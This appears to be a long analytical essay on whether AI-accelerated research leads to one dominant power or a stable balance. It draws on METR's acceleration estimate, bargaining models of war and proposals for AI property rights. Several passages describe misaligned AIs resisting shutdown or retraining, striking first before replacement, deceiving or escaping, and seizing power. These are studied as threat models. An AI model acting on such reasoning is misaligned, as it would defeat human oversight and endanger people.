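The best evidence for a faster-than-exponential race comes from METR, an evaluation organisation whose staff spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

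Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

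In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on that report, estimates how much AI must be helping researchers to produce such a result. Progress comes from more training compute as well as better algorithms, so to double the overall pace, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' work and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of the work done, so researchers need to work 2² to 3², or 4 to 9, times as fast. Because ideas also get harder to find, Cotra settles on roughly 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

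If better models speed up researchers even more, the acceleration compounds, and Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But in her calculation, ten times as much research work with the same chips makes algorithms improve only about 3.2 times as fast, and less than that as the easy ideas run out.

Outsiders can't easily check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed information that could speed up other developers. METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers see early signs of this.

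The arrival of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before they answer, also offers a less dramatic explanation. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, finds that the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first of these models appeared in September 2024. Models without this training improved by only 6 points a year. This looks like a switch from one straight line to a steeper one, whereas runaway growth should keep getting steeper. But a straight line on an index does not prove that power is growing steadily, since nobody knows how much power an extra point represents.

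The pseudonymous LessWrong writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), suspects that Anthropic's acceleration came from the same switch OpenAI had made earlier. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the best models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, but they aren't. Each company sped up once, and Anthropic caught up with OpenAI and overtook it after its own acceleration.

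METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist, since it thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. They still disagree about what sustains the faster pace now, and most of the evidence is secret. If nostalgebraist is right, the race looks fairly smooth, because a technique that put one company ahead eventually reached its competitor. If METR is right, such techniques may matter less than which company has the best AI systems for doing AI research.

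Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds no acceleration on one of its four measures, which is based on unusual machine-learning problems. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Progress may therefore have sped up mainly on the kinds of task that companies train for. These include a lot of AI research, but not necessarily running an army or an economy.

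### A sharp break in OpenAI's training record

The record that Pachocki published gives a different measure of progress, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, or 7.1 times as fast.

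A sevenfold change looks much more like a leap than a doubling does. But the LessWrong writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had fallen behind its own schedule. On this account, it failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026 and then used two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has described the model from that month in similar terms. If so, the old trend was unusually slow and the new one is temporarily fast, and AI need not have caused the difference.

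Even so, the episode shows that a single company's progress can be uneven. A rival watching OpenAI in 2025 would have seen little progress in pretraining, then faced two years' worth a year later. Someone who wants power to shift smoothly should worry about delayed progress that arrives all at once, whatever caused the delay.

Loss is also an incomplete guide to what a model can do. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has published his company's loss curve in reply to Pachocki. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers loss an excellent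 research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, partly because it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning at all.

The general capability indexes show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. In December 2026, METR researchers suggested that this may be because models differ in how well they use extra output, such as long written reasoning. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports this as a hypothesis that METR has reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research. Until somebody explains the discrepancy, the sevenfold figure is weak evidence that OpenAI's power has begun to grow seven times as fast.

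### How far apart the developers are

Dario Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the best models improve by 14 points a year, the rate Epoch AI gives, a company three months behind trails by 3.5 points and one a year behind trails by 14. About 10 points separate OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, and its o3, from April 2025. If the best models started improving by 28 points a year, the 3.5-point and 14-point gaps would double, even if every company stayed the same number of months behind.

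It is unclear from METR's figures whether the leader is pulling away. When METR includes models from all developers, the rate of progress falls from 1.9 to 1.4 times the earlier rate, so Anthropic might be pulling ahead of the others. But METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than those of other companies.

Public comparisons also leave out companies' unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could conclude that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. Including the internal models rules out that reading and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Since other companies have unreleased models too, the real gaps between companies could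 be wider or narrower than the public ones. A rival that relied on public information might not learn that it had fallen behind until it was too late to respond.

### Whether shifting power settles into a few end states

A gradual shift in power could still end abruptly. According to one common argument, the present competition is unstable and can end only with one actor dominating, several actors reaching a lasting arrangement, or an existential catastrophe.

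The argument starts from the possibility that AI will give one competitor a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to disable every rival's forces, including nuclear weapons, with little harm to itself. Whoever had this advantage would have a strong reason to use it to make their position permanent, because they would know that it might not last and that a rival could have it next. It seems unlikely that several countries would hold such an advantage in turn and each let it lapse. So the competition continues only until somebody wins, the competitors find a way to stop anyone from winning, or they lose control of the AI.

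The only other possibility is a cold war that never ends. Hostile powers would keep building better AI and pointing weapons at one another for centuries, and none would ever gain a lead large enough to exploit, or none would ever exploit it. Even a small annual risk of collapse makes this unlikely. If there is a 2 percent chance each year that the balance gives way to dominance or catastrophe, and neither can be undone, the balance has an even chance of lasting 34 years and a 13 percent chance of lasting a century.

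The answer depends on whether the other outcomes are permanent. Suppose a dominant power has a 4 percent chance each year of losing its position to a group of rivals. Leaving catastrophe aside, the world would then alternate between dominance and balance, spending two-thirds of its time in balance. Past dominance has faded in this way. The United States had no serious military rival in 2000, and now it has one. People who expect dominance to last this time rely on the argument that AI makes lock-in possible.

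Amadori and colleagues describe two alternatives to the dominance doctrine. Supporters of the extinction doctrine mostly agree with the dominance doctrine's supporters about the speed of AI progress, but expect people to lose control of superintelligence. Supporters of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without giving any country the means to defeat all the others. On this view, nobody gets a decisive advantage, so nothing forces the competition to end. A country that did win would still face the danger of an AI-enabled coup.

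### The race between attack and defence

*The Polarity Problem* tries to work out when one winner is likelier than several. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine two AI systems that each want power. The first to become capable enough prepares an attack that would permanently disable the other, and the second prepares a defence that would stop it. The first wins if

A < L + D

where A is the time needed to plan and carry out the attack, D is the time needed to put up the defence, and L is how far the second system lags behind. With a lag of 90 days and a defence that takes 30, the second system survives only if the attack takes more than 120 days.

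Under the formula, the attacker wins whenever defending takes longer than attacking, or whenever the lag alone is longer than the attack. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, someone who expects the lag to last months and attack and defence to take days each should put the chance of a single winner at 92 percent or more. If the attack instead takes about 30 days, the lag about 15 days and the defence about 3 days, the chance falls to 0.3 percent.

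The formula leaves out how quickly or unevenly the two systems develop, because it assumes that both go through the same process. This seems to contradict Buterin and Bostrom, who consider the shape of growth crucial, but growth can still matter because better AI would presumably also shorten attacks. If an attack takes 120 days, a defence takes 60 and the lag is 30, the second system survives because its defence is ready after 90 days. If better AI makes both attack and defence four times as fast, the attack takes 30 days and the defence is ready after 45, so the first system wins even though the lag hasn't changed.

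In a more detailed version, the leader attacks only if it expects to gain by it. If p is its estimate of the chance of success, it attacks when

p × (value of winning) + (1 − p) × (value of failing) > value of not attacking

Suppose the leader values winning at 100, not attacking at 20 and a failed attack at 10. It then attacks if it sees more than an 11 percent chance of success. If a failed attack is instead valued at −100, it needs more than a 60 percent chance. If failing is no worse than not attacking, any chance of success is enough. Severe consequences for a failed attack can therefore preserve a balance that would otherwise collapse.

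Uncertainty about which system is ahead also favours defence, because each system has less reason to expect to win and more reason to guard against attack. Having more rivals favours defence too, because an attacker has to defeat all of them. If it has a 90 percent chance against each and the chances are independent, it has a 73 percent chance against three rivals and a 35 percent chance against ten. The chances may not be independent, though. If all ten rivals run the same software, an attacker could use one flaw to defeat them all.

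Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think several winners would probably be safer for people than one. If each superintelligent AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values, a single winner would probably not share them, but among many AIs about a tenth would, and those could bargain on humanity's behalf. This holds only if the chances are independent, and companies that train their models in similar ways may well make the same mistake. The friendly minority would also have to be able to protect people, who might otherwise die in a war between AIs even if no AI wanted to harm them.

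Adding developers shortens the lags between rivals, but it also makes it harder for everyone to agree not to build dangerous AI at all. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are therefore unsure whether more developers would make people safer overall. They are more confident that raising the penalty for a failed attack and keeping developers unsure of who is ahead would help. Their model leaves out bargaining and treats the first clash as final.

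### Whether a single winner is only easier to imagine

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, has a more general objection. He suspects that one dominant power seems like the natural outcome partly because centralised arrangements are easier to imagine. To describe a stable world of many powers, a writer has to work out how they trade, threaten, form alliances and check one another, rather than what a single ruler or AI wants. No single person planned most of the arrangements that keep the peace today, and few people could have described them in advance.

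Bertrand Russell's forecast from about 1950 shows how assuming that a dangerous situation cannot last can mislead. He expected that by the end of the century, unless something unforeseen happened, the world would have a single government or would have suffered a catastrophe such as population collapse. Fifty years later there were still several nuclear powers and no world government. Russell saw the danger but did not foresee that leaders on both sides would come to regard nuclear war as unwinnable.

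People who still expect a single winner reply that Russell may have been wrong only because military technology stopped changing so quickly. In 2000, hydrogen bombs were still the most powerful weapons, and nobody could reliably shoot down the missiles that carried them. If AI brings back rapid change, somebody might find a defence against those missiles, and Russell's reasoning would apply again. Critics point out that the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed by treaty to limit missile defences, so cooperation helped maintain the balance as well as slow technological change.

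Evidence from longer history is mixed. The Holy Roman Empire contained about 300 sovereign states in 1648, and about seven exist on the same territory today, which suggests that power tends to concentrate. But the world as a whole has far more independent states now than in 1945. Ngo's objection is a reason to distrust anyone who is nearly certain that a balance of power wouldn't survive advanced AI, especially if their only evidence is that they can't picture how it would work. It doesn't show that the balance would survive.

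## Whether unequal parties would trade or fight

Luxembourg could never defeat Germany in a war, and Germany occupied it in both world wars. Yet today it is one of the richest countries in the world and trades peacefully with all its neighbours. A weak party can do very well beside a strong one, but only while the strong one gains more from trade than from conquest. If AI puts one company, country or group of AIs far ahead, everyone else will be as vulnerable to it as Luxembourg is to Germany.

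### The case for peaceful trade

Matthew Barnett, who has written about the economics of AI for Epoch AI, expects AIs and people to trade rather than fight. He accepts much of what pessimists believe. He thinks AIs will become better than people at nearly all work and, together with people who upgrade their own minds, will eventually hold most of the world's wealth and power. He also thinks some of them will have goals that people don't share. Still, he has put the chance of a violent AI takeover in the next 50 years at only about 10 percent, though he thinks the danger may be greater in the very long run.

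An AI that wanted to take over would have to deal with other AIs of similar strength. Wealth and power are very unequal among people, companies and countries, but a single party rarely holds more than 80 percent of the total. AIs from different developers would have different aims, and Barnett sees no reason they would automatically side with one another against people. He expects AIs to get better at coordinating gradually, which should give people time to notice a dangerous alliance and respond.

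Barnett also argues that even an AI that could take over would usually do better by earning money and buying what it wants. War uses up resources and might fail. People too weak to resist an AI would also be too weak to threaten it, so it would gain little by crushing them. He therefore expects AIs to compromise, sign contracts and obey laws, much as companies with conflicting interests do now. The laws would change a great deal, but they would develop from today's, and people would keep their property and many of their rights.

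In this future, people would lose control but live comfortably, much like pensioners who no longer work and rely on savings and state support. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, and people disagree about whether it counts as doom.

This case is persuasive against the idea of a lone AI that attacks as soon as it can. It is less clear why AIs would keep respecting the property of owners who can't defend it. One answer is that AIs would need property law to deal with one another, and an AI that helped rob people might fear being robbed next. But governments have often confiscated one minority's property while protecting everyone else's, and their legal systems survived.

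Critics also point out that Spain conquered much of the Americas while competing with England, so rivalry between strong powers did not protect weaker peoples. Barnett replies that the conquerors and the conquered had separate laws and little shared history, whereas AIs will start out inside human institutions. He also doubts that colonising Africa was very profitable for Europeans, and thinks trade would have served them better.

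### What comparative advantage guarantees

People who expect trade to continue often appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Each should specialise in the work that requires it to give up the least other output.

Suppose an AI can produce 1,000 designs or do 100 repairs in an hour, and a person can produce one design or do one repair. In the time it takes to do one repair, the AI could produce 10 designs, but the person could produce only one. If the AI gives the person four designs for each repair, it ends up with six more designs than if it had done the repair itself, and the person gets four designs an hour instead of one. Both gain, even though the AI is 100 times faster at repairs and 1,000 times faster at designing.

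But the AI will never give more than 10 designs for a repair, since it could do the repair itself in the time it takes to make 10 designs. The person therefore can't earn more per hour than a hundredth of what an hour of AI time is worth. If AI is so scarce that an hour of its time is worth $2,000, the person can earn up to $20 an hour. If anyone can run another AI for 50 cents an hour, the limit is half a cent, which is too little to buy food even though comparative advantage still holds.

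A law professor and a philosopher, Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, think AI time may stay scarce enough for people to remain useful long after AIs surpass them. AIs would be so busy with valuable work that they would pay people to do the rest. Barnett disagrees about wages, although he is optimistic about peace. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025), he starts from a standard formula for an economy's output,

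Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

where L is labour, K is capital such as factories and railways, W is land and A is the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is proportional to

A × Lᵃ⁻¹ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

An AI that can do any job adds to the supply of labour. In a production function with illustrative exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, wages fall by 84 percent if AI multiplies the supply of labour by 100 and nothing else changes. If capital also grows a hundredfold, wages still fall by 37 percent because the supply of land is fixed. Technology would have to raise productivity by 58 percent to offset that remaining fall.

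Barnett thinks wages may rise for many years, since AIs would also do research and could easily keep technology improving quickly. But he doubts that wages can rise forever. If productivity grew by just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years, it would increase by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving quickly, the shortage of land and energy will push wages down. In the past, wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long, because workers starved and the survivors became more valuable. They could stay there if employers can replace the missing workers with AIs that cost less to run than a person costs to feed. Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within a century.

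He accepts that people could avoid starving by living on dividends, welfare or charity. But their work would be worth very little, so their security would depend on what they own and on who protects it. *On comparative advantage and AGI* compares people to horses, which still have some jobs, mostly in entertainment, but far fewer than before the car.

Comparative advantage also has nothing to do with whether the strong will seize what they want, because it compares trade only with no trade. In the example, the AI gains six designs an hour by hiring the person. Suppose computers on the person's land could produce 50 designs an hour. If taking the land meant giving up 1,000 designs once, plus the six an hour from the worker, the AI would make up the loss in 23 hours. The owner could offer to rent out the land, but the rent can't be higher than what the AI would lose by taking it.

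### Whether people would be like ants

"We don't trade with ants" is a common reply to people who expect powerful AIs to trade with humans. Grace (2023), who leads the AI Impacts surveys, thinks this reply is wrong about why we don't. Ants could do a lot of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or mending cracks in places people can't reach. A colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, and Grace guesses that $5 worth of sugar would be enough to hire it. The colony might clear away 70 grams of scraps a day, which is probably more than the crumbs on a small cafeteria's floor.

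People can't force ants to work for them, because all they can do is kill the ants and take their food. People would be better off trading, but they can't tell the ants what they want done or what they would give in return. AI and people don't face this obstacle because they can talk to each other. Even someone with no useful skills could then strike some bargains. If people could offer ants a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the kitchen, both sides would gain, and an AI could likewise offer people something to get out of its way.

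Grace admits that people may eventually be less useful to AIs than ants could be to people. Ants can do things that people can't, but AIs may one day do everything people can do, and do it better. She expects people might still have niche uses for a while after AI becomes very powerful.

Being able to communicate doesn't guarantee good terms. Dogs understand instructions and some do valuable work, but their owners decide what they eat, where they live and whether they breed, and can replace a disobedient dog with a more obedient one. AIs may also need trade less than people do because they can copy skills. A company that needs a plumber has to hire one because it can't copy a plumber's skills into its accountant, whereas an AI might be able to load the skills it needs.

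### Why wars happen when a deal would be better

If war wastes resources, both sides should prefer an agreement that shares out what the war would have destroyed. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell used this idea, the bargaining model of war, to work out why wars happen anyway. Suppose two sides each have a 50 percent chance of winning, the winner takes everything, and the war destroys 20 percent of what they are fighting over. Each side expects to get

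0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, or 40 percent

by fighting. Any agreement that gives both of them more than 40 percent is better for both than war.

A deal also exists when the sides are unequal. If one side has only a 10 percent chance of winning, it expects to get 8 percent of the total from a war, and its opponent expects 72 percent. Both would do better than that under any split that gives the weaker side between 8 and 28 percent. So a weaker party gets worse terms, but its weakness doesn't by itself cause a war.

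In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies this model to a future in which AIs are roughly as powerful as people and have goals that conflict with ours. He thinks war between the two is a serious risk, because a deal requires them to agree roughly on who would win and to trust each other to keep their word, and both conditions may be missing.

Suppose one side thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning a war, and the other thinks its own chance is 60 percent. If war would destroy a fifth of the total, the first side will insist on at least 56 percent of the total and the second on at least 48 percent. Those demands add up to 104 percent, so no agreement can satisfy both. In the model, a war this destructive becomes unavoidable once the two estimates add up to more than 125 percent.

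Goldstein expects people and AIs to disagree unusually widely about who would win a war between them. Nobody knows how to convert an AI's test score into its chance of winning, and there has never been such a war to learn from. Weapons that work on people, such as poison gas, may do nothing to software. People may also be overconfident, since many assume AIs will always be obedient tools and would put the human chance of winning close to 100 percent. Either side may bluff, and the other would find it hard to tell.

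None of this makes war likely if both sides are equally unsure who is ahead. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein found, in their model of competing AIs, that such uncertainty can make an attack less attractive. It becomes dangerous when each side overestimates its own strength. Better tests of what AIs can do, and war games that both sides trust, should reduce that danger.

### When power shifts too quickly for a deal

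Two sides that agree on who would win now may still fight if one of them expects to be much weaker later. The rising side can promise to keep to the terms of a deal, but it can demand new ones once its rival is weak. The declining side may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

A numerical example shows how much depends on speed. Suppose two sides are dividing an income of 100 a year for ten years, 1,000 in total. If they fight, the winner takes everything from then on, and the war costs each side 15. The declining side would win today with probability 0.6, so it expects

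0.6 × 1,000 − 15 = 585

from fighting now. Suppose its chance will fall to 0.1 next year. If it keeps the peace, the best it can hope for this year is the whole 100. Next year there will be 900 left, and its rival could expect 0.9 × 900 − 15 = 795 from a war. The rival will therefore never give up more than 105. Peace can bring the declining side at most 100 + 105 = 205, so it attacks.

If the declining side's chance of winning instead falls only to 0.55, the rival could expect 390 from a war next year and might give up as much as 510 to avoid one. Peace can then bring the declining side up to 610, more than the 585 it expects from fighting now, so a deal is possible. In this example, the declining side fights if its chance falls by more than about 8 percentage points in the first year.

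The declining side can lose most of its power without a war if it loses it slowly. If its chance falls by 5 points every year, from 0.6 to 0.15 in the tenth year, a deal exists in each year along the way. A much more destructive war also makes a deal possible. If fighting would cost each side 250, even the sudden fall to 0.1 leaves both of them better off at peace:

| Declining side's chance of winning | Cost of war to each side | What it expects from war now | Most it can get from peace | Outcome |
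|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 0.6 to 0.1 next year | 15 | 585 | 205 | War |
| Falls from 0.6 to 0.55 next year | 15 | 585 | 610 | A deal exists |
| Falls by 0.05 every year, from 0.6 to 0.15 | 15 | 585 | 610 | A deal exists every year |
| Falls from 0.6 to 0.1 next year | 250 | 350 | 440 | A deal exists |

The two assumptions behind a self-preserving balance are therefore linked. Unequal parties can keep trading, even as their relative strength changes, if the change is gradual. But if growth rates diverge so sharply that one side leaps ahead within a year, the parties may fight even when they have good reason to trade.

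Goldstein gives historical examples of such preventive wars. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from building nuclear weapons. Some historians think Germany went to war in 1914 partly because it feared Russia's growing strength. In a conflict with AIs, people would probably be the declining side. They might try to shut down capable AIs while they still could, and AIs that expected this might strike first.

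An AI can also be the declining side. Suppose a misaligned AI is briefly stronger than the people who made it, but expects them to replace it soon with a better aligned successor. It would have the same reason to act quickly as the declining side in the example. Barnett finds this argument for a sudden takeover stronger than the others he has replied to. He hopes that flexible institutions would give such an AI a better option, such as campaigning openly for its own rights.

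Some disputes are hard to settle because they are about power itself. An AI that accepts an off switch becomes weaker, and one that is allowed to improve itself becomes stronger, so any compromise changes the terms of the next negotiation. Goldstein therefore suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and preventing AIs from improving other AIs. In the example, this would make the fall gradual instead of sudden.

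Goldstein also worries about how such a war would end. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies keep wars limited by stopping at obvious lines, such as a river or the first use of nuclear weapons. These lines work best when they matter to both sides. Armies have a reason to spare each other's cities because each has its own to lose. AIs may have no cities or civilians, and their data centres may be in the middle of human cities. Goldstein considers giving AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that the two sides would at least have a border to fight over.

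The bargaining model applies best to parties of roughly comparable power. Goldstein excludes AIs vastly stronger than people, because they would lose almost nothing in a war, as a person loses nothing by stepping on an ant hill. If AIs were nearly that strong, people might have a 0.1 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy only 1 percent of the total. People could then hope for a bargain that gave them between 0.1 and 1.1 percent. In an economy a thousand times the size of today's, 0.1 percent would equal everything the world now produces. Even a very weak humanity could therefore have Barnett's comfortable retirement, but it would depend on an agreement that the AIs would lose very little by breaking.

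### Sea powers and steppe powers

Whether unequal parties trade or fight depends heavily on the offence-defence balance, which is the cost of attacking compared with the cost of defending against the attack. Suppose a weak country owns goods worth 100. Its strong neighbour could capture 60 of that in usable condition, or earn 20 by trading, so it will trade if an attack would cost it more than 40. If every 1 that the weak country spends on defence adds 3 to the cost of attacking, it can make itself safe for about 13. If every 1 adds only a third, safety would cost 120, more than everything it owns.

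Vitalik Buterin thinks this balance shapes whole societies. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he draws on the historian Sarah Paine's theory contrasting sea powers with land powers. An island state such as Britain is hard to invade, so it can safely welcome foreigners and pursue trade. On the Mongolian steppe, where nothing stops an army, the rule was "kill or be killed, conquer or be conquered". Buterin also mentions Switzerland, whose mountains helped it stay free while the Nazis and their allies surrounded it.

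Britain is an awkward example, because it was also one of the most successful conquerors in history. The sea protected it from its neighbours without preventing it from conquering India. A defensive advantage keeps unequal parties trading rather than fighting only if the weaker party has it too.

Technology also changes the balance between attack and defense. In ancient China, followers of the philosopher Mozi helped cities build better walls, which saved many of them from conquest until armies developed better ways to break through. AI could change the balance much faster, though it isn't clear in which direction. It might find and repair software flaws before anyone could exploit them, or it might exploit them first. Goldstein points out that distance usually protects the weak, since an army loses strength the further it travels. But a cyberattack can reach the other side of the world in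 less than a second, so distance would probably do less to protect the weak in a world of competing AIs.

### Whether legal rights could make trade credible

Even if both sides want to trade, each needs some assurance that the other will keep its promises. People get that assurance from courts, but AIs can't use them because the law treats an AI as its owner's property. Salib and Goldstein argue that this pushes people and capable, misaligned AIs towards war. A company that finds its AI pursuing the wrong goal has a strong reason to shut it down or retrain it, which gives the AI a strong reason to resist. Police and governments will take the company's side.

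They model this as a prisoner's dilemma. If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Whatever the other side does, each side gets more by attacking, so both attack and together get 2,000 instead of the 6,000 they would have had at peace.

Threatening AIs with punishment wouldn't help much, because an AI that already expects people to switch it off has little left to lose. A treaty between people and AIs not to attack each other wouldn't help either, because if one side broke it and won, there would be no court left to enforce it and perhaps nobody left to bring a case. A legal right not to be shut down has a similar weakness, since people might withdraw it as soon as it became a burden.

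Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, much as companies can. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked. A court could enforce a contract of that size. There could be billions of these small deals, and an attack would end them all.

In Salib and Goldstein's illustration, each trade is worth 3 to each side and attacking a peaceful partner is worth 5,000, so peace is worth more only if the two sides expect at least 1,667 trades. If each trade has a 0.05 percent chance of being the last, they can expect 2,000 trades worth 6,000, and peace is better. If the chance is 0.1 percent, they can expect only 1,000 trades worth 3,000, and attacking is better. Salib and Goldstein don't mean these numbers literally, but any version of the argument works only if both sides expect to keep trading for a long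 time.

War is still possible in this model even with trade. If one side expects the other to attack, it does best by attacking first, because otherwise it would get nothing. Legal rights make peace a stable outcome alongside war, but each side has to believe that the other will choose peace.

Barnett supports AI rights for similar reasons. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024), he argues that an unaligned AI with legal freedom could pursue its goals openly and would have less reason to deceive people or escape. *Beyond Control* adds that an AI that owns property has something to lose, so courts could fine it. The essay also considers the objection that society doesn't give thieves a right to what they steal merely because they can steal it. It replies that governments can refuse to bargain with thieves only because governments are much stronger.

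The most serious objection is that rights could make misaligned AIs strong enough to stop needing the deal. An AI that can own property can buy chips, earn money with them and buy more. Salib and Goldstein limit their main argument to moderately powerful AIs, which would risk a lot by fighting. They concede that much stronger AIs might not need anything from people or have any reason to fear them. People who foresaw this would have a reason to attack early, like the declining side in the bargaining example. Some critics therefore want to withhold property rights until developers are confident that AIs share human values.

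People might also break the bargain. If AIs came to own 95 percent of all capital within a few years but couldn't vote, governments would be under strong pressure to tax or confiscate it. AIs that expected this would have little reason to rely on their rights. Giving them a share of political power might reassure them, but if each AI had a vote, AIs would soon outnumber human voters, since anyone can copy an AI. Rights would be easier to honour if AIs accumulated wealth over decades, because both sides could then renegotiate taxes and representation as their strength changed.

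## Spreading power through defensive technology and open access

Defensive technology can protect a weak party even after a stronger one loses its reason to keep a contract. Vitalik Buterin's strategy, which he calls d/acc, is to speed up technologies that make people harder to attack, as long as those technologies don't depend on a powerful authority to run them. The "acc" is short for acceleration, and the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential.

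Buterin first set this out in *My techno-optimism* (2023), where he describes two fears. The first is that a superintelligent AI that turned against people might leave no survivors, whereas he thinks even a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would leave some places intact. The second is that a government could use AI to stay in power forever. In the past, the rulers of a large empire couldn't watch everyone and had to rely on local officials, so some places stayed fairly free. AI could watch everyone and replace the officials. When Buterin wrote the essay, OpenAI was serving over a hundred million customers with 500 employees. He worried that similar technology would let 500 people, or even a board of five, control a whole country.

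Buterin wants d/acc to reduce both dangers at once by making it harder for anyone, human or AI, to overpower everyone else.

The follow-up essay *d/acc: one year later* (Buterin, 2025) explains what goes wrong if people adopt only part of the strategy. If they spread technology without favouring defence, attacks stay easy, and eventually somebody causes a catastrophe or gains permanent power by offering protection. If they build defences but put a central authority in charge, the authority may itself be the danger. Buterin's example is COVID-19, which may have come from government-funded research and which the World Health Organization took years to recognise as airborne. If they build defences and try to halt other progress, whoever ignores the halt gets ahead. Buterin accepts that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have succeeded so far, but doubts that such restraint can work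 forever.

### What d/acc would speed up

Buterin gives his clearest numbers for biological defence. They come from a July 2025 essay that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo reposted with comments as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). Buterin guesses that filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4. Instant tests that tell people to stay at home could cut it by another factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by 1.5. If R₀ is the number of people each patient infects without these measures, the number with them is

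R = R₀ / (4 × 3 × 1.5) = R₀ / 18

For measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, R₀ is about 15. R is then 0.83, so each patient infects fewer than one other person on average and the outbreak dies out. An attacker would need a disease more contagious than measles, or one that the filters and tests miss. But this result depends on nearly everyone taking part. If cleaner air only halves transmission, R is 1.7 and the outbreak grows.

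Defences like these also leave governments with less reason to restrict people. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin hopes that clean indoor air and vaccines people can make locally would remove the need for mandates. More recently, *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that keep people safe without taking away their freedom.

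In cyber defence, the defender can move first, because developers can search a program for flaws before releasing it and can sometimes prove mathematically that it does what it should. Buterin expects that once everyone has AI that is good at finding flaws, developers will find nearly all of them before attackers can. He points to the falling number of bugs per thousand lines of carefully written code, although his figures come from a chatbot's survey of the evidence. Some flaws will remain because programmers misunderstand what people want. He also concedes that if only the attacker has a superintelligent bug-finder, the attacker will find plenty to exploit. Cyber defence therefore depends on spreading the best tools as well as inventing them.

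Defending against manipulation is harder, because people often disagree about who is manipulating whom. Buterin likes Community Notes, a system on the social network X that adds corrections to misleading posts. It favours notes that users from across the political spectrum approve, so a manipulator can't succeed just by mobilising one side. He also wants people to have AI on their own devices that acts in their interest and warns them about scams and false claims. Someone targeted by a superintelligent persuader would then have an adviser nearly as clever as the persuader. Equipping everyone would take years, so he would start with politicians, officials and programmers at important companies.

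The physical part of d/acc is mostly about surviving on local supplies. Buterin argues in *My techno-optimism* that most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains rather than explosions or radiation. A town that can produce its own food and power is harder to starve or blackmail, and the equipment it needs to do this is of little use to an attacker.

### Liability and a brake on computing power

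AI safety researchers objected that all this might take half a century, while superintelligence could be a few years away. Buterin found this the most convincing criticism of his first essay, so in *d/acc: one year later* he considers two ways to slow dangerous development.

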